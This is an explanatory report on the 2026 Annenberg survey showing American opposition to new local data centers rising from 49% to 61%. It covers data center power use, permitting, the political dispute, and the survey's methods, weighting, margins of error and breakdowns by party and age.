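# The 2026 Annenberg survey on American opposition to local data centers

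## Data centers and what the survey reported

In the summer of 2026, 61% of American adults opposed the construction of new data centers in their area, up from 49% in the spring. A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, including those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), an August 11 release that compares two national surveys. The spring wave reached 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, and the summer wave reached 1,320, most of them the same people, between June 16 and July 19.

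Opinion of AI itself hardly changed over those months. In the spring, 42% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 39% in the summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey's topline document listing the exact questions and the percentage choosing each answer, puts the drop at 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Because that interval includes zero, the drop is not statistically significant. The rise in opposition to data centers is far too large to dismiss in the same way. Growing negativity about AI therefore seems a poor explanation for that rise, although people who already disliked AI may have turned against local data centers.

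The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, founded in 1993, studies how communication shapes public understanding of politics, science and health. Its Institutions of Democracy division runs repeated national surveys on public opinion and political behavior, and SSRS, an independent research company, conducts the interviews. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported the spring wave and listed the data center result last of four key findings, but by August that result was the headline.

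The survey question referred to "new data centers in your area" without defining "data centers" or "your area". Data centers range from plain warehouses on industrial estates to campuses the size of an airport, so respondents could have pictured very different facilities.

### What a data center is

A data center can range from a closet of computers inside an office to a group of buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), which notes that some counts include only whole buildings. Wiseman (2026), writing for Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, describes the usual contents: racks of servers (the computers that do the work), units that distribute power to them, cooling equipment, and backup generators that typically burn diesel. About half of the electricity runs the computers. Cooling takes roughly another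 40%, according to Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, and lighting, security systems and losses in the wiring account for the rest.

Data centers long predate the current AI boom. They store people's photos and files, stream music and video, and process online purchases. AI has added training, in which computers build a model from very large amounts of data, and inference, in which they run the finished model to answer requests.

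Both depend on specialized chips that need more power than ordinary ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a typical server processor has a power rating of 150 to 350 watts, while an advanced graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common chip in AI work, can reach 350 to 700 watts. Training also uses the chips heavily. In one experiment the briefing describes, researchers trained a large model for eight hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The GPUs ran at an average of 93% of capacity, and the machine drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, about what six or seven average American homes use. A large training run links many such machines to work on the same model at once, which is one reason to put them on a single site.

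*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that manufacturers shipped over 1.5 million servers with AI chips to the United States in 2024 and will ship 4.4 million in 2030. The forecast relies on industry shipment data, which analysts revise often. In the latest revisions, they lowered the expected number of chips but raised expected spending on them, because the market is moving to fewer and more powerful units.

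The industry calls its largest facilities "hyperscale". The usual definition is a data center with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor space, though some occupy a million square feet or more. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will cover about 3,650 acres.

The number of data centers in the country depends on what one counts. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* puts it at more than 4,000. Wiseman cites a commercial directory that listed 4,767 on September 4, 2026, with the most in Virginia (674) and Texas (537). She also cites a Pew analysis from April that found more than 1,500 others in some stage of development. In that analysis, 87% of existing sites are in urban areas, while 67% of planned sites are in rural areas. Much of the new construction is therefore planned for places that have had little to do with the industry.

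### Megawatts and gigawatts

Developers and officials usually measure a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest, gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Floor area is a poor substitute because a building full of AI chips can use many times the power of an older one with the same floor area.

A common way to make megawatts concrete is to convert them into homes. The Congressional Research Service calculates that 100 MW running all year delivers 876 million kilowatt-hours, enough for a little over 80,000 average American households using 10,566 kilowatt-hours each. Wiseman uses a rougher rule of 400 to 600 homes per megawatt, which would give 40,000 to 60,000. Household use varies widely by region, and such comparisons in news coverage are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. On either conversion, the new hyperscale sites, at 100 to 1,000 MW each,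 need as much electricity as a town or a city.

The largest AI site now in operation is at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest site under construction that Epoch tracks, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

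"IT power" here means the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other systems add to that, and Epoch's standard multiplier of 1.2 for a company such as Amazon would bring New Carlisle's total to roughly 1,240 MW. Two news reports can therefore give different figures for the same site and both be correct, if one gives total power and the other gives IT power. Epoch's researchers estimate the figures by counting cooling units in satellite photographs, reading permit documents and, where they can, multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page puts about 80% of the results within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means between about 740 and 1,450 MW of IT power, so its lead over Colossus 2 is far from certain.

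Capacity also differs from the electricity a data center uses over a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. Over a year, 649 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 74 GW. But operators request much more grid capacity than their data centers use on average, because they keep spare equipment and take some equipment down for maintenance. Assuming data centers use half the capacity requested, the projection implies 148 GW of connections.

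Some planned data centers will not be built. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis that expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

### The approvals a project needs

A large data center generally needs permission to use the land, environmental permits, and a connection to the electric grid, and different bodies grant these.

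Cities, counties and townships decide through their zoning rules whether a data center may go on a given site. Where the rules do not already allow one, the developer may have to request a rezoning or a special use permit, which can bring additional public hearings, according to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide for the construction industry. A more detailed site plan review then covers traffic, drainage, noise and screening from neighbors. The hearings give residents their most direct chance to object. Residents booed and shouted at one in Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, in August 2026. States determine how much power local governments have to refuse data centers, and can take that power back. West Virginia has done so for data centers that it certifies as "high impact".

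States issue most environmental permits. Data centers usually need them for their backup generators, because diesel exhaust pollutes the air. One data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 245 of these generators. A site that generates its own electricity from natural gas needs an air permit for that too. The laws, such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, are largely federal, but the federal government has delegated much of the permitting to state agencies, and states can add stricter rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* finds no federal requirement that applies to every type of project.

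Interconnection is the process by which a large power user gets approval to connect to the grid. The developer applies to the local utility, which checks whether the system could carry the extra demand when it is most strained, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If it couldn't, the project waits for new lines or power plants, which usually take several years longer to build than the data center, according to Lawson and colleagues. State commissions regulate utilities and their rates. In much of the country, a regional grid operator is also involved.

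The federal role in these connections is unsettled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees most of the regional operators, but it has historically let the states decide how large customers connect. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* reported that in June 2026 the commission ordered six operators to justify or change their rules for these customers. State regulators had opposed an earlier Department of Energy proposal for minimum federal terms, according to the law firm White & Case.

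The main Texas grid exchanges almost no electricity with neighboring states, so the federal commission has no authority over the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The state's Public Utility Commission (PUCT) oversees ERCOT instead. In August 2026 about 300 proposed data centers of 75 MW or more were going through ERCOT's new study process, according to Walton (2026) in the trade publication *Utility Dive*.

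A developer can try to avoid the wait by building a power plant on site. According to an industry analysis that Lawson and colleagues cite, about a quarter of planned data center capacity is supposed to get its electricity this way. Only 2.2% of the announced on-site power was running by mid-2026.

### The dispute in August 2026

Two governors had acted against data center projects before the Annenberg release came out. Kathy Hochul of New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers on July 14, and Greg Abbott of Texas halted projects in ERCOT's interconnection process on August 3, two weeks after the survey's last interviews. On July 18, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) describes them as the first nationwide effort of the kind, though some drew only about a dozen people. Amy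 Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, is a co-founder of HumansFirst, the group that coordinated the protests. She and some other organizers did not want a moratorium (a temporary halt on approving or building a kind of project). The groups involved asked for openness about planned projects, protection of natural resources, well-paid union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. Josh Levi, president of the industry's Data Center Coalition, replied that companies were working with residents and officials so that data centers would "strengthen, not strain" the places where they operate. The Trump administration wanted faster construction and had tried to calm fears about electricity bills with a pledge, announced in March, under which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of their power. More than 300 organizations had joined by mid-August, but the pledge has no enforcement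 mechanism. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the opposition "lunacy", and on August 13 protesters gathered outside his Philadelphia office. In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), Matt Levendusky, a political scientist and the Institutions of Democracy chair at the Annenberg center, described the issue as one of the few on which Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis agree.

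## How the survey was made

Both Annenberg waves drew on a probability panel, a group of people whom researchers recruit by random selection and then interview repeatedly. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel Methods Report*, by Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024) of SSRS, gives the fullest account of the panel and covers its first wave, in May 2024. No such report on the 2026 waves appears to be public, although SSRS (2026) documented a separate Annenberg survey on vaccines, conducted July 1 to 5, in similar detail. SSRS may have changed some procedures for the AI survey since 2024.

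### From a home address to an interview

SSRS sorted home addresses into five regions and nine predicted types of household, such as "Likely Spanish Speaking" or "Likely Conservative Republican", then drew a random sample from each combination. This helped it reach enough people in groups it was worried about missing: adults without a high school diploma, Hispanic and Black adults, Spanish speakers, people aged 18 to 24, and Republicans, especially Trump supporters.

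People who responded filled in a registration survey before SSRS asked them to join the panel. Some then declined, but SSRS already knew their age, party, education and internet use. It could therefore estimate which kinds of people refuse and later give more weight to panel members who resembled them.

SSRS invited 2,678 panel members to the May 2024 survey, and 1,620 (60%) completed it. SSRS then dropped those who did not from future waves, except for new recruits without a high school diploma.

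Most members answer online. In 2024 they received a personal link by email and text message, up to six email reminders, and an electronic gift card when they finished. For members who preferred the phone, an interviewer called up to five times, asked for the person by name, and read the questions aloud in English or Spanish. The median online survey took 24 minutes, and the median phone interview took 41. Few interviews are done by phone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Institutions of Democracy Panel March 2025 Judicial Study Methodology Report* (2025) lists 58 among 1,363, and the 2026 releases mention "a small sample of phone respondents" without a number.

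### Weighting

College graduates made up 36% of adult citizens but 52% of the people who completed the May 2024 survey. Men with no more than a high school education were 19% of adult citizens but only 7% of respondents. SSRS corrects for such gaps by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. After weighting, college graduates made up 38% of the sample and men with no more than a high school education made up 17%, so each man in that group counted as more than two respondents on average.

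The weighting starts from the odds of selection. If SSRS picked one in every 5,000 addresses of some type, each address picked stands for 5,000. Su and colleagues then describe three corrections, for people who never registered, people who registered but did not join, and people who joined but skipped the first wave. In each case, SSRS raised the weights of the remaining people who were most like those missing.

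Next, SSRS adjusted the weights until the sample matched the citizen population on several characteristics. The Census Bureau's Current Population Survey supplied most of the targets, including sex, age, education, race, region, and home ownership. SSRS also matched population density, voter registration, civic engagement, and the 2020 presidential vote. For the vote, it compared the votes people recalled with certified results in five groups of counties. This guards against a sample with too many supporters of one party, provided that people remember their vote and report it honestly. The weight in the 2026 toplines has "recall" in its name, so recalled vote is probably still used, but the toplines do not show whether the election is now 2020 or 2024.

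Finally, SSRS capped the most extreme weights so that no single respondent could sway the results too much. This is one reason the weighted shares above fall slightly short of their targets.

None of these steps accounts for how close a respondent lives to an existing or planned data center. Matching on population density should keep the mix of urban and rural respondents about right, but two equally rural counties can have very different histories with the industry.

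### Design effect and margin of error

Weighting makes a sample more representative and its results less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. For *n* respondents with weights *w*, Su and colleagues calculate it as:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

The design effect is the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. It equals 1 if everyone has the same weight. If four people have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, the weights add up to 4 and their squares add up to 5.5, so the design effect is 4 × 5.5 / 16, or about 1.4.

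The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for the summer wave. Dividing the sample size of 1,320 by 1.67 gives 790, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

The margin of error follows from this. It is half the width of the 95% confidence interval:

1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.25 / 1,320) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which applies when a result is 50%. Sampling error is greatest at 50%, so pollsters use that value for the whole survey. For a result of 61%, the margin is slightly smaller, at 3.4 points.

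Smaller groups have larger margins of error. The figures below come from the same formula, on the assumption that the design effect of 1.67 holds within each group, which is only roughly true.

| Group, summer wave | Respondents | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 1,320 | ±3.5 |
| Democrats | 643 | ±5.0 |
| Republicans | 515 | ±5.6 |
| Independents | 157 | ±10.1 |
| Ages 18–29 | 213 | ±8.7 |
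| Ages 30–49 | 521 | ±5.5 |
| Ages 50–64 | 292 | ±7.4 |
| Ages 65 and over | 289 | ±7.4 |

Among independents, 53% opposed new data centers in their area. The margin of error was 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 43% to 63%.

Changes among independents are also hard to track because there are few of them and their definition changed between publications. The survey counts people who lean toward a party with that party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's May topline lists 115 independents in the spring wave. Its August topline lists 162 in the same wave, apparently because it adds people who did not give a party. The share of independents in that wave who said the government had done too little to regulate AI is 72% in the May topline and 61% in the August one. The summer figure is also 61%, so comparing it with the May topline would wrongly suggest an 11-point drop.

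### The question

The data center question began "Overall, would you (oppose) or (support)" and ended "the construction of new data centers in your area?" The wording was the same in both waves. The parentheses probably mark words that appeared in a different order for some respondents, a common precaution, though the toplines do not explain them. The five answers were:

- strongly support
- somewhat support
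- neither
- somewhat oppose
- strongly oppose

The "not sure" column in the toplines shows 0% for the data center question in both waves, while 26% of respondents in the spring were not sure how AI would affect household utility costs. Most likely the data center question did not offer "not sure", and people with no opinion chose "neither" along with people who saw good arguments on both sides. Offering a middle answer also tends to lower both support and opposition compared with polls that leave it out.

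Other pollsters have specified the data centers' size, distance or purpose, which this question leaves open. In March, Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) asked about data centers that would support AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked about construction within three miles of the respondent's home. From June 21 to 23, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) told likely voters that the industry was building "massive data centers" to meet demand from AI.

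Such details can greatly affect support. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports an August poll of 2,007 adults in which 42% supported building more data centers in the United States for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but only 31% supported building more to train AI models. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a survey experiment in Germany, varied the features of a proposed data center and found that support depended heavily on them. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and that preference was large even compared with the effect of a substantial rise in electricity prices.

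Actual votes suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compared 47 local measures from November 2026. The side that wanted restrictions averaged 76% of the vote where the ballot text used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. But only nine measures left the words out, and different towns voted on different proposals, so the wording may not explain the difference.

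The 61% opposition to "new data centers" is a poor guide to how people would judge a particular project with a known size, site and owner. The question's vagueness matters less when comparing the two waves, because the wording was equally vague both times. But a respondent might have pictured something like a warehouse in March and, after months of news about enormous campuses, pictured one of those campuses in July. Opposition would then rise even if that person's opinion of each kind of building had stayed the same.

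The surrounding questions also changed between the two waves. The data center question is number 7 in the AI series, after a block about AI's effects on different parts of life. The spring block included medical research, the one area where most people expected AI to help. The summer block left it out and added privacy, children's safety online and jobs, the three areas with the most pessimistic answers. If respondents saw the questions in numbered order, those in the summer had just considered these three areas before the data center question, which could have raised opposition a little. A large effect is unlikely, because the question on whether government regulates AI too little comes between the block and the data center question, and answers to it barely changed.

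### Interviewing the same people twice

Of the 1,320 people in the summer wave, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. This overlap makes a change in opinion easier to detect.

Two separate samples can give different results just because the second happens to include more people who dislike data centers. Interviewing the same people both times removes most of this chance variation, since someone who was strongly opposed in March and still is in July adds nothing to the measured change.

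The precision gained by interviewing the same people twice depends on how closely their two answers agree. If both waves are equally precise and the correlation between answers is *r*, the margin of error for the change is √(1 − *r*) times the margin from two separate samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a correlation of 0.55 for the data center question, which would cut the margin by about a third. The margin actually fell by about a quarter, from just under 5 points to about 3.5, perhaps partly because the correlation uses all five answer options, while the change in opposition depends only on whether a person was opposed.

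The center's headline comparison treats the waves as separate samples, even though some people were interviewed in both, which makes the test stricter than it needs to be. The center also calculated the within-person change, the average change in the answers of people interviewed in both waves, and found nearly the same rise. This rules out the possibility that the rise appeared only because opponents of data centers were more likely to come back for the second interview.

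### Dropout, repetition and noncitizens

The panel has shrunk from 1,620 interviews in May 2024 to 1,363 in March 2025, and then to 1,330 and 1,320 in the two waves of 2026. Of the spring respondents, 93% returned in the summer, which is a good rate.

But a high return rate reveals little about the people who never joined the panel. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a panel that is also a random sample of adults. 92% of the panelists invited to an August survey responded, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had turned down the original invitation or since left the panel. SSRS does not give an equivalent figure for the Annenberg panel, but it may well be just as low.

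Weighting can correct this only where the missing people differ in ways SSRS measured. People who keep answering long surveys about politics may follow the news more closely than others of the same age, education and party, and so may have heard more about data centers. The match on civic engagement should reduce this difference but is unlikely to remove it. A steady bias would shift the 49% and the 61% by similar amounts and have little effect on the rise between them. The rise itself would be biased if people who follow the news closely were also the first to change their minds.

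The interviews themselves could also have changed opinions, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who had never thought about data centers might answer the question in March, then notice the subject in the news and have a firm opinion by July. In *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) followed members of an Australian panel through four waves of questions about social cohesion. They found little evidence that repeated questions firm up opinions in this way. Across 33 questions, people's answers were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent.

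*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) reports more mixed results from a randomized experiment on Pew's panel. The experiment left 1,000 panelists without questions about news and media for 11 months and invited 10,855 others to six surveys on those subjects. There was no sign that the extra surveys made people more engaged with politics, but they did change an answer. In the frequently surveyed group, 50% said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of the other group. Amaya and her colleagues think the frequently surveyed group probably answered more honestly.

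Neither study tested a new local issue that was suddenly in the news, where conditioning seems most likely. On the other hand, Annenberg respondents had answered the data center question only once before, not six times. The 79 summer respondents who had not taken part in the spring could serve as a check, but the margin of error for so few people is about 14 points. Evidence from outside the panel is more useful. Politico, using a different pollster, also found opposition rising during 2026.

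The survey also leaves out noncitizens and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The center's releases describe the sample as citizens but often attribute the results to "Americans" or "U.S. adults". Citizens are the right group to ask for predicting elections, but noncitizens also live near data centers and pay electricity bills.

### Field dates and events

SSRS conducted each wave in two parts. In the spring it interviewed 659 people between February 17 and March 1, and 671 between March 9 and 20. In the summer it interviewed 652 between June 16 and 28, and 668 between July 7 and 19.

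Two state actions came before the summer interviews began, and respondents could have heard about either. On June 4 the New York legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). In Texas, the Office of the Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) mentions a first directive that Abbott issued on June 10.

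Governor Hochul did not sign the legislature's bill. She issued her own order on July 14, during the second summer period. The nationwide protests took place on July 18, one day before interviewing ended. The Texas halt of August 3 came too late to affect the answers.

New York's order is unlikely to explain much of the 12-point rise in opposition. If half of the second group, 334 people, answered after the order, they would make up about a quarter of the whole sample, and opposition among them would have had to rise by about 47 points to account for the full increase. Even if all 668 had answered after it, opposition among them would have had to rise by about 23 points.

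A smaller effect is possible. Comparing the June and July groups might reveal one, but the topline does not give the data center answers by period. It gives a margin of error of about 5 points for each group, so the two would have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

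## What changed between March and July, and among whom

In the spring, about half of American adults opposed new data centers in their area. By the summer, a clear majority did, and the growth was all in strong opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's August topline gives the answers in both waves:

| Answer | Spring (%) | Summer (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 7 | 5 | −2 |
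| Somewhat support | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| Neither | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| Somewhat oppose | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Strongly oppose | 31 | 44 | +13 |
| **All support** | 21 | 14 | −7 |
| **All opposition** | 49 | 61 | +12 |

The center added up the totals before rounding, so they can differ by a point from the sum of the rows.

### Stronger opposition

The 13-point rise in strong opposition has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The 2-point fall in mild opposition could be due to chance. The share of opponents who said they were strongly opposed rose from about 63% in the spring to about 73% in the summer.

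Support fell between March and July, and the number of opponents for every supporter rose from 2.3 to 4.2. By July, strong opponents alone outnumbered all supporters by three to one.

About as many adults were mildly opposed in the summer as in the spring, but many of them may have been different people. If everyone who moved took one step toward opposition, about 2% of adults went from strong to mild support, 7% from mild support to "neither", 12% from "neither" to mild opposition, and 13% from mild to strong opposition. Mild opposition would have lost about as many people as it gained. These moves, by about a third of adults in total, would be enough to account for the change in results. Some people surely jumped several steps, and others moved toward support. The center has not published a table matching each person's spring and summer answers, so the actual paths are unknown.

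### How certain the rise is

The center puts the rise at 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Anyone can check that interval from the published figures. The first step is to find each wave's standard error, which is the typical distance between a survey's estimate and the true figure when only the luck of the sample is at work. For a share *p* among *n* respondents:

standard error = √(design effect × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

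The design effect, which allows for the precision lost through weighting, was 1.68 in the spring and 1.67 in the summer.

- Spring: √(1.68 × 0.489 × 0.511 / 1,330) = 0.0178, or 1.78 points
- Summer: √(1.67 × 0.606 × 0.394 / 1,320) = 0.0174, or 1.74 points

For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1.78² + 1.74²) = 2.49 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.9 points on either side of the 11.8-point rise, which matches the published interval apart from rounding. The rise is 4.7 times its standard error. If opinion had not changed, two samples like these would differ by at least that much about twice in a million times.

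The center's within-person estimate, based only on the 1,241 people who took part in both waves, is a rise of 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. It leaves out 89 people who did not return and 79 who took part only in the summer, which makes it 0.7 points higher than the estimate that includes them, but this difference is too small to mean much.

The interval is narrower because much of the sampling error cancels out when the same people answer twice. Both methods rule out a trivial rise, but a true increase of either 9 or 16 points would fit the data.

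The center also called the rise the largest shift on any AI question in its surveys. Only five of the AI questions appeared in both waves, however, and two of those were about how much people had heard about AI and how often they used it.

A confidence interval also doesn't cover any error caused by the change between waves in the questions just before this one. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9, in which 49% said data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby, up from 30% in January. Pew asked about effects rather than support for construction, so the size of its change is not comparable, but the direction is the same.

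### How many people changed sides

A net rise of 12 points could mean that 12% of adults became opponents and nobody stopped being one, or that 40% became opponents and 28% stopped. The center has not published how many people moved in each direction, but we can estimate the numbers roughly from its within-person interval.

Give each person a score of +1 for moving into opposition, −1 for moving out of it, and 0 for staying on the same side. The average score is the share who moved in minus the share who moved out, which the center reports as 0.125. The more people moved in either direction, the more the scores vary and the wider the interval becomes. The calculation works backward from that width:

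1. Half the width of the interval is (16.1 − 9.0) / 2 = 3.55 points. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 1.811 points, or 0.01811.
2. Squaring this, multiplying by the 1,241 people and dividing by a design effect of 1.67 gives the variance of the scores, 0.244.
3. Every mover's score has a square of 1 and everyone else's has a square of 0. The variance is therefore the total share who moved, minus the square of the average score. The total share who moved is 0.244 + 0.125² = 0.260.
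4. If 26.0% moved in all, and 12.5 points more moved in than out, then about 19% moved into opposition and about 7% moved out.

Combined with the spring result, these estimates give the following picture, in percentages of all adults:

| | Opposed in summer | Not opposed in summer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed in spring | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| Not opposed in spring | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

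More than a third of the people who were not opposed in March had become opponents by July. Only about one in seven of the March opponents were no longer opposed in July.

The design effect is the weakest part of this reconstruction, because the center reports 1.67 for the summer survey as a whole and the figure for changes in individual answers could be different. With a design effect of 1.4, the estimates become 22% joining the opposition and 9% leaving it. With 2.0, they become 17% and 5%, so far more people joined than left in both cases.

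The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.55, which offers a partial check on the table above. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect consistency, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no help in predicting the second. The table has 42% of adults opposed both times. If the two answers were unrelated, that figure would be about 30% (49% of 61%). The difference implies a correlation of about 0.5 on the simpler question of whether a person was opposed. This is slightly below 0.55, as it should be, because reducing five answers to two loses information. The correlation on the simpler question could reasonably be lower still, in which case somewhat more people moved in both directions than the table shows.

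A correlation of 0.55 also means that people's views changed by different amounts. Some people moved a long way toward opposition, while others stayed where they were or moved back. If everyone had moved by the same amount, the correlation would have been near 1. The center published this figure for four questions, and it was lowest for the one on data centers, although the question on how much people had heard about AI was close at 0.56.

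Some of this movement was random wavering rather than a change of mind. Someone with no firm view might choose "neither" one day and "somewhat oppose" another. This probably accounts for part of the 7% who left the opposition and a similar number of those who joined. Because such shifts tend to cancel out, they are a poor explanation for the net rise.

### Party

The August topline also breaks the results down by party and age. The margins of error below are for the change in total opposition and assume a design effect of 1.67 in every group. They are somewhat too wide because they treat the waves as separate samples. Accounting for the repeat interviews would probably reduce them by about a quarter.

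| Group | Opposed, spring (%) | Opposed, summer (%) | Change (points) | Margin of error for the change | Strongly opposed, spring (%) | Strongly opposed, summer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57 | 69 | +12 | ±6.7 | 37 | 54 |
| Republicans | 39 | 54 | +15 | ±7.8 | 24 | 36 |
| Independents | 51 | 53 | +2 | ±14.2 | 31 | 41 |
| Ages 18–29 | 58 | 70 | +12 | ±11.6 | 44 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 52 | 60 | +8 | ±7.8 | 35 | 45 |
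| Ages 50–64 | 45 | 58 | +13 | ±10.4 | 25 | 42 |
| Ages 65 and over | 41 | 57 | +16 | ±10.4 | 22 | 38 |

Opposition clearly rose among both Democrats and Republicans. Each group probably included mostly the same people in both waves, because the center took party affiliation from an earlier survey and used the word "stable" in the variable's name. If so, the rise among Republicans did not come from opponents of data centers starting to call themselves Republicans.

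Democrats remained more opposed than Republicans, by 18 points in the spring and 15 in the summer. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 3-point narrowing is well within sampling error. The center reported that majorities in all three party groups opposed local data centers. This is true of the sample but less certain of the population, because the Republican figure of 54% has a margin of error of almost 6 points and the true share could be just under half.

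Independents may not be an exception to the rise, although their measured increase was only 2 points. Each wave included about 160 of them, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 16. The difference between their change and the Republicans' is also within the margin of error for separate samples. Accounting for people interviewed in both waves might make that difference barely statistically significant, but with so many possible comparisons, one or two will look significant by chance.

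Other polls suggest that the summer figure for independents is too low. Annenberg found independents level with Republicans, but the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of about 3,200 adults, found them between the two parties. Gallup's March poll did too, with strong opposition among 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Independents also fall between the parties in Annenberg's figures for strong opposition.

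The baseline for independents also depends on which Annenberg topline is used. The May topline puts spring opposition at 57% among Democrats, 38% among Republicans and 54% among independents. The August topline gives 57%, 39% and 51% for the same interviews. The national figure is 49% in both, because only the grouping changed. The August topline added 47 independents, mostly people left out of the party breakdown in May, and they were evidently less opposed than the original 115. It also has eight more Democrats and nine fewer Republicans, so the Annenberg Public Policy Center must have reclassified a few other people as well. Independents' summer figure of 53% is a 2-point rise from the August topline's baseline but a 1-point fall from the May topline's, though neither is distinguishable from no change.

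Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that opposition grew much faster among Democrats than among Republicans in the six months to July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026), 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Annenberg instead found a slightly larger rise among Republicans, but the margin of error for the difference between the parties' changes is about 10 points, so the survey could easily have missed a somewhat faster rise among Democrats. Strong opposition rose by 17 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans, although that difference is within sampling error too. Politico's poll also started earlier, in January, before Annenberg's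 first interviews. Annenberg's data neither confirm nor rule out the growing partisan divide in Politico's poll.

### Age

Adults under 30 were the most opposed in both waves. In the summer, 70% of them opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 57% of people aged 65 and over. That 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real. Most of the decline with age that the Annenberg Public Policy Center described is between adults under 30 and the next age group. Opposition in the three older groups was 60%, 58% and 57%, and those differences are well within the margin of error.

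Opposition declined more clearly with age in the spring, falling steadily from 58% among the youngest to 41% among the oldest. Since then, it has risen most among the oldest group, by 16 points, and least among people aged 30 to 49, by 8. Older people may be catching up, but the 8-point difference between those increases is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 13 points. Repeat interviews would reduce that margin to between 9 and 10 points, still more than the difference.

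The ranking also depends on how one measures a rise. Opposition among young adults had less room to grow because more of them were already opposed in the spring. Their 12-point rise equals 29% of those who had not been opposed then, about the same as the 27% for the oldest group.

They did differ in where the new opposition came from:

| | Support, spring (%) | Support, summer (%) | Neither, spring (%) | Neither, summer (%) |
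|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 10 | 8 | 33 | 22 |
| Ages 65 and over | 33 | 17 | 26 | 26 |

In March, people aged 65 and over were the age group most favorable to data centers, with 33% in favor and 41% against. By July, their support had fallen by half and was no higher than that of people aged 50 to 64, while the share choosing "neither" had stayed the same. Support among young adults was already low in March, but the share of them choosing "neither" fell by a third.

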